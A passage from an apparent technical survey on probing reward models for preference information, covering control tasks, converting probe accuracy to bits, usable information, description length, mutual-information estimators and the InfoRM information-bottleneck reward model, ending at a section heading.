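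Comparing a probe with a control task still catches errors. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained a probe with 1,024 hidden units to read an object's colour from the activations of six models. In one of them, a Llama model, the probe scored 0.82 on the real task and 0.88 on the control. Without the control, the results for all six models would have counted as positive findings.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction behind control tasks. They treat probing as estimating mutual information, for which any probe q gives a lower bound:

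I(Y;Z) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|Z),

where H_q(Y|Z) is the probe's average loss on new data. A better probe gives a higher bound and can't exceed the true value except through sampling error. So they recommend using the best-performing probe available, however complex, and argue that there is no difference between extracting the information and learning the task. To put the result in context, they subtract the information left after a control function has removed something from the states. When they removed the sentence context and kept only the word, BERT's states gave higher estimates than this control for parts of speech in just five of eleven languages.

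*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) replied that information theory can distinguish a rich representation from a probe that learned the task. It also found that the errors of control tasks and control functions differ only in irrelevant terms, and that in practice the two methods mostly select the same probes. *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends reporting the trade-off between accuracy and complexity instead of picking one probe. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that a few studies found complex probes more accurate, but with similar relative trends.

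For oversight models, the right probe capacity depends on the probe's purpose. A developer who wants to build a better judge from existing hidden states should use whichever probe predicts best on new pairs, since it doesn't matter whether the model or the probe computes the preference. But a reward model's scalar head is linear, so a linear probe on the same state is suitable for finding out what information that head could have used.

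Control tasks can misjudge how selective a probe is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it the least selective in the study, although another test in the same study had ranked it the most selective. The contradiction comes from attributing success on random tags to the probe alone, when hidden states that make each word easy to identify also make random tags easy to memorise.

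Preference data also lack an obvious counterpart to the repeated word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows one way to choose a counterpart. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from one point in a model's written reasoning will lead to a correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat the second control, so they were detecting more than position. For preferences, a researcher could shuffle labels among response pairs that differ in length by a similar amount.

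The simpler and more common control is to shuffle all the training labels. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), probes on 13 models classified the state of the evidence a model had been given into three categories, with accuracies from 69% to 91%. With shuffled labels, they averaged 33%, which is chance. The drop shows that the accuracy depends on the real labels, but a probe that uses a superficial cue would pass this control too. To check for such cues, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also trains a classifier on short character sequences from the text, without hidden states.

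If Kirin had shuffled only the training rows' labels, the leak would have stayed hidden, because each test row's mirror image would have had a random label. Flipping the labels of whole pairs before making the rows would have exposed the leak, because the probe would have scored well on meaningless labels.

### What reward training added

Researchers can resolve part of this dispute by fitting the same probe, with the same training pairs, to a reward model and to the language model it started from. What the probe can learn by itself should be about the same in both cases, so most of the difference in accuracy comes from reward training.

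*DiT-Reward* (2026) compared training a small reward head on a frozen image-generation model with training the whole model. The head alone already predicted people's preferences between images, and training the whole model on the same data added 5.3 to 9.5 percentage points on four test sets. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) used the same linear probe on reward models trained by different methods. Its own method, ANCHOR, beat a simple one by 4.1 points on the dataset used for training and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two others. The study cautions that its probe detects overall preference but doesn't show which qualities of a response it reflects.

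A gain of this kind shows that the preference became easier to extract, not that the states contain more Shannon information.

Subtracting accuracies can also hide a change. Suppose a probe on the original model predicts 65% of choices from tone, and a probe on the reward model predicts 65% from correctness. The difference is zero, even though reward training made information about correctness available to the probe. *Conditional probing* (2021) avoids this by fitting one probe to the original model's states and another to both models' states together. Any improvement from the first probe to the second must come from what the reward model's states add.

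A five-point difference also means more when there is little room to improve. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) suggests placing a probe's score between a floor, set by what simpler information predicts, and a ceiling, set by what the full input allows. For Kirin's 61.5%, a rough floor is the 52.9% from always choosing the longer reply, and a rough ceiling is the 72–75% that full reward models reach. The probe is about 40% of the way from the floor to the ceiling. Converting accuracy into an amount of information, in bits, takes a further calculation.

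### Six qualities in MRMBench

MRMBench, a benchmark built by Huo and colleagues, uses probing to test for six qualities of a response separately: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The harmlessness labels come from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. The rest come from HelpSteer, in which every response has a rating from 0 to 4 on each quality. The AAAI conference published the final version, by Wang, Huo and colleagues, in March 2026.

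The task is to classify single responses rather than pairs. An easy version merges the ratings into two classes, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and a hard version merges them into three. For each dimension, the researchers freeze the reward model, take its last-layer state at the final token, and train a linear classifier on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 examples. They then test it on about 1,000 more. The main results cover eleven reward models and five ordinary language models used as baselines. The table compares one baseline, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, the reward model with the highest average on the easy version.

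| Dimension | Larger class in the training data | Baseline | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53% | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Helpfulness | 58% | 66.3% | 71.1% |
| Correctness | 60% | 69.4% | 72.6% |
| Coherence | 68% | 67.0% | 69.9% |
| Complexity | 87% | 89.1% | 91.1% |
| Verbosity | 75% | 79.1% | 82.2% |
| Average | | 75.2% | 79.6% |

The baselines already had most of the accuracy, and harmlessness accounts for about 40% of the total gain. However, one sentence in the paper describes the baselines as reward models trained on preference data, which doesn't fit how the paper discusses the results. If that description is right, the gain reflects a difference in the kind or amount of reward training.

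The high scores for complexity probably mean little. Five of the eleven reward models scored exactly 90.9% on it, most likely because their probes put every test response in the larger class, "basic", which made up 87% of the training data. If so, a probe that ignored the hidden states would do as well as nearly all of the reward models. No model ranked near the top on every dimension, which the researchers take as a sign that reward models struggle to capture several qualities at once.

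Huo and colleagues then asked whether these scores predict how good a policy the reward model produces. They trained ten reward models from two language models, using 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs. They used each reward model to train the same starting policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured how often the trained policy beat the original. The correlation between probe accuracy and win rate was above 0.8 on each dimension. For overall quality it was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for scores on RM-Bench and 0.34 for scores on RewardBench, two benchmarks that test whether reward models rank pairs correctly.

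With ten reward models, a 95% confidence interval around 0.89 runs from about 0.6 to 0.97, so the advantage over RM-Bench could be chance. The ten also differ only in their starting model and amount of data. More data could improve both the probe's accuracy and the policy, which would produce a high correlation without helping anyone choose between reward models from different developers. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, however, retraining the reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at selecting the policy's best image captions but lowered its accuracy on the benchmark.

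The paper also introduces inference-time probing, which aims to show which dimensions, such as harmlessness, a reward model relies on for a particular score. For each dimension, the researchers cluster the hidden states of labelled examples and find the centre of each cluster. They then measure the distance from a new response's hidden state to every centre, and interpret a short distance as reliance on that dimension. For example, a request for instructions to make a pipe bomb is close to the harmlessness centres.

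Distance is weak evidence of reliance, since a state can be close to the harmlessness examples just because the text is about bombs. The distances do seem useful for flagging responses that are unlike the labelled examples. When the researchers dropped responses far from every centre during PPO training, the policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they dropped the same number at random.

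### Looking for the feedback in the policy

In an earlier study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2024), Marks, Abdullah and colleagues looked for preferences in the model that had learned from the feedback. They defined learned feedback patterns as the changes that feedback training causes in a model's activations and that improve its results on the training task. They wanted to recover the feedback from the activations and compare the result with the actual feedback.

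In the first task, the researchers rewarded three small models for positive film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), so the correct value for each word was known. They selected the five layers whose weights had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to represent those layers' activations as a few active features.

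To train the probe, the researchers compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". They used the distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" as the implied reward for "great", and the negative of the distance between "awful" and "okay" as the implied reward for "awful". The probe learned to predict these values from the features, and the researchers compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

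The probe got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones, but it barely recovered the order of the ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.02 and 0.09, and only the highest value was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that the models may not have learned such fine distinctions, or that a linear probe on five layers may be too weak to find them.

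In two further tasks, on helpfulness and toxicity, the probes only had to predict whether the feedback would be positive or negative, and they reached 99.8–100%. But the examples were dataset entries rewritten to be positive, neutral or negative, and a language model may well represent such plain differences before any feedback training. The baseline was a probe with random weights, so the study doesn't separate what feedback training added from what the original model already had.

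Intervening on the autoencoder features provides more direct evidence. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of the features and picked out those related to the sentiment task. Setting these to zero lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and left it at 1.43 in the third. At least some of these features therefore seem to influence what the models write, though the effect is small.

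## Expressing retained information in bits

Kirin's corrections lowered a network's accuracy at predicting preferences from 95.2% to 64.7%, a fall of about a third. The network's information about people's choices, measured in bits, fell by more than nine-tenths. Accuracy understates the loss because guessing already scores 50%, and the first few points above 50% add very little information.

### From accuracy to bits

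Suppose the two possible labels are equally common, so the label Y has one bit of entropy, and a probe predicts it correctly with probability a. Once we know the prediction, all that remains to find out is whether it was right. That uncertainty is at most the entropy of a coin with bias a,

h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a).

The prediction therefore gives at least 1 − h(a) bits about the label. Since the probe computes its prediction from the hidden state Z, the data processing inequality guarantees that Z contains at least as much:

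I(Y;Z) ≥ 1 − h(a).

| Result from Kirin's study | Accuracy | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, corrected | 61.5% | 0.04 bits |
| Network, corrected | 64.7% | 0.06 bits |
| Fully trained reward models, for comparison | 72–75% | 0.14–0.19 bits |
| Linear probe, as first reported | 84.5% | 0.38 bits |
| Network, as first reported | 95.2% | 0.72 bits |

When accuracy is close to 50%, the minimum is about 2.9 times the square of the advantage over guessing, so doubling the advantage quadruples the minimum. An accuracy of 55% guarantees 0.007 bits, and 60% guarantees 0.029 bits. As a result, the corrected linear probe is only a fifth to a quarter of the way from always choosing the longer reply to a fully trained reward model when measured in guaranteed bits, compared with about 40% of the way when measured in accuracy.

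If one label is more common than the other, the label's entropy H(Y) replaces the 1 in the formula. Keeping the 1 can give a positive number of bits when there is no information. For example, five reward models scored 90.9% for complexity in MRMBench, which the formula for balanced labels converts to 0.56 bits. But their probes probably put every response in the larger class, and a probe that does this provides no information.

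### What log loss adds

The formula gives only a minimum because accuracy treats a lucky guess and a confident, correct prediction as equal. Imagine two probes that are both right on 61.5% of pairs. One is 61.5% sure of every answer, which gives 0.04 bits per pair. The other is certain, and right, on 23% of pairs and has to guess on the rest, so it is right on 23% + 38.5% = 61.5%. It gives 0.23 bits per pair, about six times as much. (If no predictor of any kind could beat 61.5%, then 0.23 bits would also be the most that Z could contain.)

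Log loss distinguishes these two probes. It is the average of −log₂ q(y|z) over held-out pairs, where q(y|z) is the probability the probe gave to the person's choice. Subtracting it from H(Y) gives the lower bound on I(Y;Z) that Pimentel and colleagues use. The evenly unsure probe has a loss of 0.96 bits, and the sometimes certain one 0.77 bits.

A probe's loss can also be worse than its accuracy suggests. A probe that gives 99% confidence on every pair but is right on 61.5% has a loss of 2.57 bits, and subtracting this from 1 bit gives −1.57 bits. The probe's poor probabilities make this bound useless, since hidden states can't contain a negative amount of information. Multiplying the probe's log odds by a single factor, fitted on separate validation pairs, would recover the 0.04 bits.

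This sensitivity to confidence makes log loss a good detector of overfitting. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten passes through SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models became less sure of the correct label well before they started to choose the wrong one. By the tenth pass, the estimated information on held-out examples was at its lowest for all four models, but accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak.

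Measuring small amounts of information requires large test sets. For the probe that is 61.5% confident in every prediction, the estimate from a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.33 bits. With 8,000 test pairs, the 95% interval is 0.04 ± 0.007 bits. With 500 pairs, it widens to 0.04 ± 0.03 bits, which nearly includes zero.

### Usable information

The log-loss bound depends on which probe the researcher trains. Pimentel and colleagues treat this as a shortfall to reduce with better probes. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead make the dependence part of their definition of usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

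Let V be a family of predictors, such as all linear probes or all fine-tuned versions of one language model. Each predictor f outputs a probability for every label, either after receiving an input x, written f[x], or with no input at all, written f[∅]. The input can be the text or a hidden state. Then

- H_V(Y) is the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[∅](Y) that any predictor in V can reach;
- H_V(Y|X) is the lowest expected value of −log₂ f[X](Y) that any predictor in V can reach;
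- I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X) is the usable information, also called V-information.

The definition has one technical condition, which is that predictors must be able to ignore the input. If a predictor in V gives certain probabilities for some input, V must also contain a predictor that gives those same probabilities for every input and when there is no input. A logistic regression with an intercept meets the condition because its input weights can all be zero. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative.

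If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear predictors of a numerical Y with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, usable information equals the R² of a linear regression multiplied by the variance of Y. Unlike mutual information, usable information can depend on which variable is predicted from the other. For example, some functions used in cryptography are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so a predictor with limited computing power can work out the output from the input but not the input from the output.

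Processing can raise usable information, as in this example with preferences. Suppose people choose the shorter response when a prompt asks for a quick answer and the longer one when it asks for detail. Let u be +1 for a quick answer and −1 for detail, and let v be +1 if response A is shorter and −1 if it is longer. People choose A exactly when u × v = +1. If all four combinations are equally common, a linear predictor that receives u and v can do no better than give each response a 50% probability on every pair, so the usable information is 0 bits. If a layer of the network computes u × v and stores it as an extra number, a linear predictor can use that number to predict the choice without error. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the Shannon information is 1 bit both before and after.

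The data processing inequality doesn't apply because it assumes that anyone who can predict the label from c(Z) can also predict it from Z, by computing c first. A restricted family V may not contain this combined predictor. For example, linear predictors can't compute a product. If V contained every such combination, applying c could not raise the usable information.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can have high mutual information with a label but little usable information about it, if it encodes the label in a very nonlinear way. A reward model's scalar head is linear, so it could not use information encoded this way.

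### Estimating it pair by pair

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned the definition into a short procedure:

1. Fit one predictor, g′, on training inputs and their labels.
2. Fit another predictor from the same family, g, on the same labels with an empty input. It learns only how common each label is.
3. For each held-out example, compute −log₂ g[∅](y) + log₂ g′[x](y).
4. Average these values to estimate the usable information.

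The value in step 3 is the example's pointwise usable information. For balanced preference labels, g gives each label 50%, so the value is 1 + log₂ p, where p is the probability g′ gave to the person's actual choice. The value is 0.85 bits if p is 90%, zero if p is 50%, and −2.32 bits if p is 10%. A negative value means the predictor would have done better on that pair by ignoring the text.

Strongly negative values can reveal wrong labels. In CoLA, a dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not, one of the ten lowest values was for "Cynthia chewed.", which is labelled ungrammatical. Ethayarajh and colleagues thought the label was probably a mistake. But pointwise values are less stable when a dataset has little usable information. Correlations between different models' values for the same examples were above 0.80 on SNLI, but between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, the harder dataset. Preference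 labels are also hard to predict, so the value for a single pair should be interpreted with caution.

Xu and colleagues also proved a limit on the error when a researcher estimates usable information from N examples. The limit has two terms. One grows with the complexity of V, and the other depends on how extreme the predicted probabilities can be. Both typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N. For preferences, the limit is too loose to be useful. With 10,000 pairs, 95% confidence and probabilities restricted to between 10% and 90%, the second term alone is 0.18 bits, several times the 0.04 bits that Kirin's linear probe guarantees. The intervals from held-out pairs are much narrower, but they apply to the trained predictor, which may not be the best in V. In *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), Frey and Ethayarajh caution that fine-tuning a large language model is not guaranteed to find the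 best predictor.

Their study shows that the same text can inform two observers differently. GPT-5-mini decided whether to select products on the online marketplace Etsy, and a fine-tuned Llama model predicted those decisions from the listings. Listings written after the release of ChatGPT contained 0.143 bits more usable information about GPT-5-mini's decisions, over 40% of the largest increase possible. A study with people found little or no change in the information they could use. The increase means that GPT-5-mini's decisions became easier to predict from the text, but it doesn't show whether the model selected more products, fewer or the same number.

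### Counting the effort of extraction

A probe can reach the same final log loss on two representations but need 1,000 labels with one and 10,000 with the other. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that accounts for this difference. In their setup, Alice has the hidden states and the labels, while Bob has only the hidden states. The description length is the number of bits Alice must send for Bob to recover every label. She can send fewer bits if the hidden states predict the labels well, but Bob also needs the predictor.

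The online code avoids sending the predictor. Alice sends a first block of labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until no labels are left. With K possible labels and a first block of t₁ examples, the total is

t₁ log₂ K + the sum of the probe's log losses on each later block, before it has trained on that block.

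For example, suppose there are 10,000 preference labels, and encoding the first block of 1,000 takes 1,000 bits. A probe trained on this block has a loss of 0.99 bits per label on the next 3,000 labels, and retraining lowers the loss to 0.965 on the last 6,000. The total is 1,000 + 2,970 + 5,790 = 9,760 bits. If the representation were easier to learn from, so that the loss fell to 0.965 right after the first block, the total would be 9,685 bits. The final loss is the same in both cases, and the 75-bit difference measures the extra effort needed to learn from the first representation.

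In the variational code, Alice sends the probe explicitly. She and Bob agree in advance on a probability distribution for the weights. The number of bits needed to send the probe is then the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and the one Alice learns, so weights that can stay imprecise take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the random-tag control task from Hewitt and Liang. In ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, the random tags took 64% more bits to send than the real parts of speech with the variational code and 75% more with the online code, because the probe had to memorise the random tags. The probe was still more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%), so accuracy alone would suggest that this layer encodes the random tags better. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was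 higher for the random tags in eight, but their description length was never shorter.

Voita and Titov concluded that the two codes agree. This contradicts earlier work on images by Blier and Ollivier, which found variational codes much looser. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still cites that earlier result as grounds for trusting the online code more. Voita and Titov's own figures also show a disagreement on coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the only one of their seven tasks with two labels. They compared the trained ELMo with a copy in which the weights above the lowest layer were random. For the second layer, the variational code was shorter for the random copy (54,300 bits) than for the trained model (56,800), while the online code was longer for the random copy (65,000) than for the trained model (55,000). Preference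 labels also have two values, and the online code is easier to run because it needs only an ordinary probe, so it seems the safer choice.

With preference data, sending the probe can take more bits than it saves. At 0.0385 bits per label, Kirin's corrected linear probe could save at most about 308 bits on 8,000 labels. It has 2,048 weights, so Alice would save bits overall only if each weight took less than 0.15 bits to send. A heavily regularised probe might achieve this, but failing to save bits wouldn't show that the hidden states lack the preference. The total description length also depends on the order in which Alice sends the examples, so Ethayarajh and colleagues consider it unsuitable for measuring how difficult a dataset is.

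### Preference datasets in bits

Researchers can measure usable information in the text itself, before any reward model exists. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad et al., 2024) does this for three preference datasets, using T5-base, a small language model, as the predictor. SHP consists of pairs of Reddit comments, in which the preferred comment is the one with more upvotes. HH-helpful is the half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data in which crowdworkers judged helpfulness. UltraFeedback has no human labels, and its preferences come from GPT-4's scores.

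The two responses in SHP gave T5-base 0.117 bits about which one people preferred. A predictor that was equally sure of every answer would need about 70% accuracy to match this. For UltraFeedback the figure was 0.025 bits, equivalent to about 59% accuracy. Either GPT-4's scores are harder to predict than Reddit votes, or predicting them requires abilities that T5-base lacks. Distinguishing these explanations by usable information would require a stronger predictor.

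Zhang and colleagues then measured how much of the information comes from length. They used conditional usable information, which is the reduction in loss when a predictor that already has a given feature also receives the full text. They also repeated the text of the shorter response until both were equally long, to see how much information remained without a length difference.

| What T5-base learns from | SHP | HH-helpful |
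|---|---|---|
| The difference in length alone | 0.066 bits | 0.037 bits |
| The full text, beyond the difference in length | 0.069 bits | 0.079 bits |
| The responses after equalising their lengths | 0.031 bits | |
| The original text, beyond the equalised version | 0.073 bits | |

For SHP, length alone provides more than half as much information as the full text. Length matters less in HH-helpful, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the difference between web votes and paid crowdworkers. These figures don't show whether the voters were wrong to favour length, since longer comments may have answered the question more fully.

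The SHP figures also give an idea of the measurement error. Length provides 0.066 bits and the text adds 0.069, for a total of 0.135 bits, more than the 0.117 from the text alone. This difference could be real, since a model can use a length difference more easily when it is given as a number than when the model has to work it out. But the equalised version provides 0.031 bits and the original text adds 0.073, for a total of only 0.104 bits, less than the original text provides alone. Extra input can't lower the true usable information, so these estimates must be off by at least 0.013 bits in total. Zhang and colleagues treat anything above 0.01 bits as a real effect. The effect of length is well above that, but results near the threshold are doubtful.

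Some features fell below the threshold. The rarity of the words in a response gave 0.006 bits on SHP as a whole, though it passed in specialised forums such as *askscience*. The non-English parts of UltraFeedback gave 0.0003 bits. Zhang and colleagues infer that UltraFeedback is effectively an English dataset, but T5-base learned mainly from English text, so the result may reflect the predictor as much as the data.

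They also used pointwise values to choose training data. From about 43,000 pairs in the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, they removed those with negative values, leaving about 35,000. They trained Mistral-7B on these with direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. After training on the filtered data, the policy gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in 64.6% of unfiltered test pairs, compared with 60.4% after training on all the data and 60.7% after removing pairs at random. On UltraFeedback, removing almost half the pairs changed this figure by only half a percentage point.

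Filtering of this kind may discard some of the best human judgements, and the test can't reveal this. A pair has a negative value when a small model assigns a high probability to the response that the labeller rejected. The label may be wrong, or a careful labeller may have noticed an error that the small model didn't detect. Removing both kinds of pair would make the remaining labels easier to predict.

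### Estimating mutual information directly

Other methods try to estimate Shannon's mutual information without choosing a family of predictors. One traditional approach uses nearest neighbours. For each hidden state, it finds the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour with the same label, then counts the states of either label within that distance. If the labels are balanced and independent of the states, the count will be about 2k. If the states form separate clusters for each label, it will be about k.

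Distances become uninformative in high dimensions unless the sample is enormous. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain that when the smallest detail in the data is 1/r of its range, the sample must be much larger than r to the power of the number of dimensions. With r = 2, twenty dimensions require far more than a million examples, and the 2,048 dimensions of Kirin's states would require more than 10^616. They note that in practice traditional methods often fail at around ten dimensions.

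Neural estimators replace distances with a trained network, the critic, which gives a score T(z, y) to each combination of a state and a label. MINE trains it to score real combinations above shuffled ones and relies on the bound

I(Y;Z) ≥ average of T over real combinations − ln(average of e^T over shuffled combinations),

in nats. The exponential makes the second average unstable, because a few rare, high scores can dominate it. A related estimator, NWJ, uses a different second term but also becomes highly variable when the mutual information is large. InfoNCE instead trains the critic to pick out the real partner from a batch of candidates. It is more stable, but its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

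For preference labels, these estimators offer little that a probe doesn't. Any probe q(y|z) gives a critic T(z, y) = ln[q(y|z)/p(y)], where p(y) is the frequency of label y. The shuffled average weights e^T = q(y|z)/p(y) by p(y), which leaves the sum of q(y|z) over the labels. That sum is 1 and ln 1 = 0, so the unstable term disappears. MINE's bound then equals H(Y) minus the probe's log loss, which is the ordinary log-loss bound. The best possible critic also has this form, with the true probabilities in place of q.

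In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared nearest-neighbour methods, MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE and MINDE, a newer estimator based on diffusion models. They built tests with known answers from synthetic data and images. Each class of method systematically beat the others on some tests, which contradicts the common belief that the estimators that need the most computation are always better.

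Abdelaleem and colleagues find that neural estimators can work with 500 observed dimensions and as few as 256 examples if only a few underlying dimensions connect the two variables. Their procedure repeats the estimate on subsets of different sizes, extrapolates to correct the bias, and rejects inconsistent results. But when they passed both variables through fixed random networks, every estimator they compared in that experiment gave too low a value, even with unlimited fresh data. Anyone applying these tools to a reward model should first test them on labels with a known amount of information, at the same dimension and sample size.

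### One bit about the label, thousands about the text

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that no future estimator can escape. Consider any method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from N examples and is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the data are like. With 50 or more examples, the method will return at most

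2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time, even if the true value is far larger. The reason is that for any complicated distribution there is a simpler one that a sample of size N usually can't distinguish from it. To construct it, keep the most common outcomes and spread the remaining probability evenly over a limited number of rare ones. If a sample contains each rare outcome at most once, it offers no way to tell whether there are a few million of them or infinitely many. A bound that is valid for the simpler distribution therefore has to stay low for both. McAllester and Stratos also found a mistake in the original proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of examples.

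The limit hardly affects preference labels, because it is 18 bits with 50 examples and 34 bits with 10,000, while I(Y;Z) can't exceed one bit. Measuring preference information is difficult because it requires a good predictor and enough pairs to detect a few hundredths of a bit.

The number of examples required is a serious obstacle to measuring I(X;Z), the information that a representation keeps about its whole input. If every response produces a different hidden state, I(X;Z) is the full entropy of the text, which is 1,000 bits for a 200-word response at, say, 5 bits per word. By the formula above, certifying that amount without assumptions about the data would take about 10^149 examples. Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, also describe the required sample size as growing exponentially with the mutual information.

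For continuous inputs, such as images with real-valued pixels, I(X;Z) may not be a useful number. An ordinary network is deterministic, so the input fixes every activation. If the activations vary continuously, stating them exactly would take infinitely many digits, so the mutual information is infinite. Computers store numbers with limited precision, which makes the value finite but dependent on the number format.

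Adding random noise to Z also gives a finite value, but that value depends on how much noise the researcher chooses to add. For a Gaussian activation with a standard deviation of 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves 3.3 bits, and noise of 0.01 leaves 6.6 bits. Across 2,048 independent activations, this choice changes the total by about 6,800 bits. Training methods that limit I(X;Z) usually make the noise part of the model, so the quantity they penalise is at least well defined.

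## Reward models trained to discard irrelevant information

An ordinary reward model can use any property of a response that helps it predict people's choices. InfoRM, which Miao and colleagues proposed in 2024, restricts this with an information bottleneck. It converts the hidden state for each response into a small, noisy representation, S, and computes the score from S. The training loss includes a penalty that grows with the amount of information S contains about the text. This is meant to make the model discard shortcuts such as length, because keeping them should increase the penalty more than it improves the predictions.

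### The objective and its bounds

InfoRM's training aims to maximise

I(S;Y) − β I(X;S|Y).

The preference term, I(S;Y), is the information S contains about the label Y. The penalty, I(X;S|Y), is the information S contains about the text X once Y is known. The weight β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that extra information.

The penalty that Miao and colleagues describe as a measure of irrelevance to human preferences also covers the reasons for those preferences, because the label records only which response won. If S shows that response A won because it followed the instruction, and not because it was polite, S contains information about the text that the label doesn't, which increases the penalty.

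Nobody can compute either quantity directly for long texts, so the training loss replaces both with bounds. For the preference term, a decoder q predicts the label from S, and

I(S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log q(Y|S).

A reward model's log loss provides the same bound as a probe's, except that training adjusts the representation as well as the predictor. The bound is trustworthy only on held-out pairs, because a model can memorise its training labels. Even on held-out pairs, a low loss is evidence about the labels, not about the criterion they were meant to reflect.

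The penalty takes two steps. The encoder that produces S receives only the text, so I(X;S|Y) = I(X;S) − I(S;Y). InfoRM drops the last term and penalises all of I(X;S), which means S also pays for information about the label. This hardly matters, since training with β = 0.1 in the simplified version is equivalent to using β = 0.11 in the original. The second step is

I(X;S) ≤ average of KL[p(S|x) ‖ r(S)],

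where p(S|x) is the distribution of S for one text and r(S) is a fixed reference distribution, in which every number in S is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. If the typical distribution of S differs from the reference, the model pays for more information than S contains.

### One pair through the model

The made-up pair about the boiling point of water shows how the loss works. A is "212" and B is the polished answer in the wrong unit. In InfoRM, S has up to 128 numbers per response, but two are enough for this example.

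1. **Encoder.** The language model computes a hidden state for each response, and a linear layer turns it into a mean and a spread for every number in S. Suppose A gets means of 1.2 and 0, B gets means of −0.8 and 0, and both get spreads of 0.5 and 1.
2. **Sampling.** Each number is its mean plus its spread times a random draw from a standard normal distribution. With draws of 0.4 for A and −0.2 for B, the first numbers are 1.4 and −0.9. The second numbers are pure noise.
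3. **Decoder.** A small network turns S into a score. If it simply returns the first number, A leads by 2.3 points, and the preference loss is −log σ(2.3) = 0.10.
4. **Penalty.** A number with mean μ and spread s costs ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²) nats. The first numbers cost 1.04 for A and 0.64 for B, and the second numbers cost nothing because they match the reference distribution. Multiplying the total by β = 0.1 gives 0.17.

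The loss for this pair is 0.10 + 0.17 = 0.27. Training can reduce it by ordinary gradient descent, because the random draws don't depend on the model's weights.

If the encoder used the second number to record tone, with means of 1 and −1 and a spread of 0.5, this would add 0.82 nats per response, or 0.16 to the loss. Recording tone is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the preference loss by more than 0.16 nats on average, which is a large reduction because guessing gives a loss of only 0.69 nats.

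The same reasoning limits the total information in S. An S with no information would incur no penalty, so at the optimum the penalty can't exceed the reduction in preference loss. Suppose a reward model gains 0.17 bits about each label, the minimum that 73.6% accuracy guarantees. S can then contain at most 1.7 bits about the two texts together if β = 0.1, and at most 170 bits if β = 0.001.

### What is worth keeping

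Whether S keeps a feature depends on how well the feature predicts the label and how many bits it takes to record. The table applies the penalty on I(X;S), with β = 0.1, to invented features that S would store exactly. It assumes that nothing else in the text predicts the choice.

| Feature | Information about the label | Cost | Worth storing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response is longer, if the longer one wins 75% of pairs | 0.19 bits | 0.10 bits | Yes |
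| Which response is longer, if the longer one wins 60% of pairs | 0.03 bits | 0.10 bits | No |
| A serious error that decides 1 pair in 100 | 0.010 bits | 0.009 bits | Barely |
| A serious error that decides 1 pair in 1,000 | 0.0010 bits | 0.0012 bits | No |

So the objective removes weak shortcuts but keeps strong ones. It can also remove a good reason that is rare, because an unusual event takes more bits to record when it happens.

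The encoder is more likely to keep a rare reason if the rest of the text points to the wrong response, since a confident mistake has a high loss. It can also merge many rare faults into a general signal for bad responses, which takes less information than recording each one. The score would then still reflect the fault, but nobody could tell from S which fault it was.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

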